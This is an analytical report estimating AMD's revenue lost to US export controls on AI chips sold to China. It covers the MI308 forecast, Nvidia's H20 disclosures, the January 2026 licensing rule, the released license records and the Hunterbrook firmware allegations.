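The revenue AMD lost depends on how much it would have sold to China without the controls. Its Data Center revenue nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, partly because of AI chips it could not freely sell in China. Growth in PC and server processors could have offset the missing AI-chip sales and kept China's share of AMD's revenue steady. AMD reported no export-control charges for 2023 or 2024, but such charges don't include lost sales.

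The table shows that AMD kept a large business in China despite the controls. The controls applied to a few of its products, and Chinese customers kept buying the rest.

### The $1.5 billion forecast

AMD estimated on its May 6, 2025 earnings call that the new license requirement for the MI308 would reduce its revenue by about $700 million in the second quarter and about $1.5 billion over the whole year. That implies a loss of about $800 million in the second half.

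These sums were large for AMD's Data Center business, which had revenue of about $3.2 billion in the second quarter, up 14% from a year earlier. With another $700 million, revenue would have been up about 39%.

Subtracting the $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the fourth quarter from the $1.5 billion leaves a rough estimate of $1.1 billion in lost revenue for 2025. If AMD had made those sales and billed them all in China, its sales there would have grown about 42% in 2025 instead of 24%.

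The subtraction assumes that the fourth-quarter sales were part of the business AMD had expected to lose. They probably were, because chief executive Lisa Su said on the February 2026 earnings call that the orders dated from very early in 2025. AMD also forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026. If those sales were for the same orders, that $100 million was delayed rather than lost, and the permanent loss was about $1.0 billion.

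The estimate also depends on AMD's forecast of demand. AMD probably had firm orders for much of the second quarter but had to guess more about the second half. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, Nvidia's equivalent chip for China. They might have treated the MI308 the same way, and AMD would then have sold less than it forecast even without the license requirement. However, the authorities were partly responding to the US controls, so some of that shortfall may be an indirect effect of the controls.

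AMD may also have recovered some of the revenue from other customers. Its suppliers have limited capacity for advanced chips, and AMD could have used the capacity it no longer needed for the MI308 to make products for those customers. AMD has not published an estimate of this effect.

The largest omission from AMD's $1.1 billion estimate is sales of faster chips, such as the MI300X, that Chinese companies might have bought if there had been no controls at all. AMD compared its expected sales with what it would have sold if the MI308 had remained legal and the 2023 rule had stayed in force. The figure is therefore an estimate of what one new requirement cost AMD in one year. The cost of all the controls since 2022 could be much higher, but AMD has given no figure from which to calculate it.

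### What Nvidia disclosed about the H20

The April 2025 requirement also covered Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia disclosed more detail than AMD about the effects. For the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales made before the requirement took effect and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, and forecast that it would lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter.

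Nvidia's investors could check that forecast against recent sales. Without the requirement, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20 chips in the quarter just ended, so losing $8.0 billion in sales the next quarter was believable. AMD did not publish the MI308's sales before April 2025, so its investors could not check the $700 million the same way.

Timing partly explains the difference. The requirement took effect during Nvidia's quarter, so Nvidia had blocked shipments to report. AMD's first quarter had ended in March, before any shipments were blocked. But AMD could still have given its first-quarter MI308 sales as a baseline.

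Nvidia's forecast loss of China revenue for a single quarter was about 11 times AMD's, although the two companies' quarters don't quite match. In the following quarter, Nvidia offset part of its lost China revenue by selling about $650 million of H20 inventory to a customer outside China.

### The January 2026 rule

The US loosened its policy on more powerful chips in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial, if sellers met certain security requirements. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the US would allow H200 sales to China.

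The rule, as published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with its working memory.

The MI325X only just qualifies. AMD lists its peak speed as 1,307.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,307.4 × 16, or about 20,918. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. The newer MI355X, launched in June 2025, is well over both limits, with a TPP of about 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. Under the rule, AMD could therefore apply to sell Chinese customers a chip it had already replaced elsewhere.

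It also set conditions that could limit AMD's sales or profit:

- **Volume.** Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount made for the US market, according to Asianet Newsable. Sellers must also screen their customers.
- **Duty.** Chips made outside the US must enter the country before the seller can export them to China, and they incur a 25% duty on the way in, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. AMD depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its newest chips, so the duty is likely to apply to the MI325X.
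- **Location.** ArentFox Schiff also reports that BIS still presumes denial for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Because the new policy is for users located in China or Macau, this restriction appears to be aimed at Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

The duty resembles the 15% of MI308 revenue that US officials had said they expected to receive, but it is easier to defend legally because it is formally a tax on imports rather than exports. It is harder to express as a share of revenue, because the government charges it on the chip's declared value when it enters the US, and AMD may sell the chip for more.

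On the February 2026 call, Su said AMD had applied for licenses for the MI325X. She also said AMD was not forecasting any revenue from China beyond the $100 million of MI308 sales in the first quarter, because the situation was changing quickly.

### Licenses for 300,000 chips

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish BIS's normally confidential license records for Nvidia and AMD. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that the companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include the H200 and the MI325X.

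Those totals combine AMD and Nvidia. Caixin's *AMD遭做空股价跌近8% 美众议院披露其对华芯片出口数据* (2026) reports that AMD requested 600,000 chips and BIS approved 300,000. If those figures were counted the same way as the committee's totals, BIS approved half of the chips AMD requested and about a fifth of Nvidia's.

Press reports give different totals for the two companies together. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, puts the approvals at 800,000 chips. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives a more exact figure of 879,868 chips across 21 applications, matching the committee's total.

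The number of chips requested is a poor guide to demand, so AMD's 600,000 does not measure the sales it lost. Companies may ask for more than they expect to sell, particularly if they expect officials to approve only part of the request. J News Network describes one application in which Nvidia asked to export 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent. BIS approved a total of 150,000 chips for Tencent.

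AMD does not publish a price for the MI325X, but at an assumed $10,000 each, the 300,000 approved chips could bring in $3 billion, twice the revenue AMD had expected to lose on the MI308 in 2025.

AMD might not be able to use all of those approvals. If the 50% limit applies to each type of chip, AMD would have to supply at least 600,000 MI325Xs to the US market before it could ship 300,000 to China. At the same assumed price, those US sales would be worth $6 billion, more than a third of AMD's Data Center revenue in 2025. That looks like a lot of sales for a chip that AMD has already replaced.

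Caixin wrote in November that AMD had still not shipped the 300,000 chips, but the evidence for this may be older than the article. The released records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", but J News Network dates the BIS summary to May 11, 2026, so that status doesn't cover the following six months.

Later evidence about deliveries mostly concerns Nvidia. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", AsiaOne reports. Several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in its most recent quarter, about 2.2% of its data-center revenue, according to ServerNews. It then stopped shipping the chip to China, though it still had licenses.

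Nvidia's experience suggests that a company can sell far fewer chips than its license allows. It also shows that some Chinese companies wanted the chips and could take delivery, so AMD's approvals may still have had some value.

### The Hunterbrook report and new limits on remote access

On the day the committee published the records, Hunterbrook Media, an investigative publisher with an affiliated investment fund, reported that it had found AMD startup firmware in software updates from IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker. This firmware prepares a processor to run when a server is switched on. BIS had put IEIT on the Entity List in March 2025, and at least six of the firmware versions were newer than that, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026).

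Hunterbrook did not establish whether AMD had supplied the firmware directly or whether the transfers were licensed. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet that AMD's shares would fall and stood to profit from the report. The shares closed down 7.72% that day. *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AMD rejected the claims and that Hunterbrook conceded it could not prove an export violation.

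The allegations do not change the estimate of lost AI-chip revenue, but they illustrate a problem with reporting revenue by billing location. Hunterbrook found nearly identical firmware at Kaytus, a server maker in Singapore whose audited accounts name IEIT as its ultimate holding company. If AMD sold processors to Kaytus and billed it in Singapore, those sales would not appear in AMD's revenue figure for China.

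The US tightened its controls again in mid-November 2026, restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips in data centers abroad, ServerNews reports. Data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies may now need fewer chips, but AMD would probably have billed its sales to them outside China.
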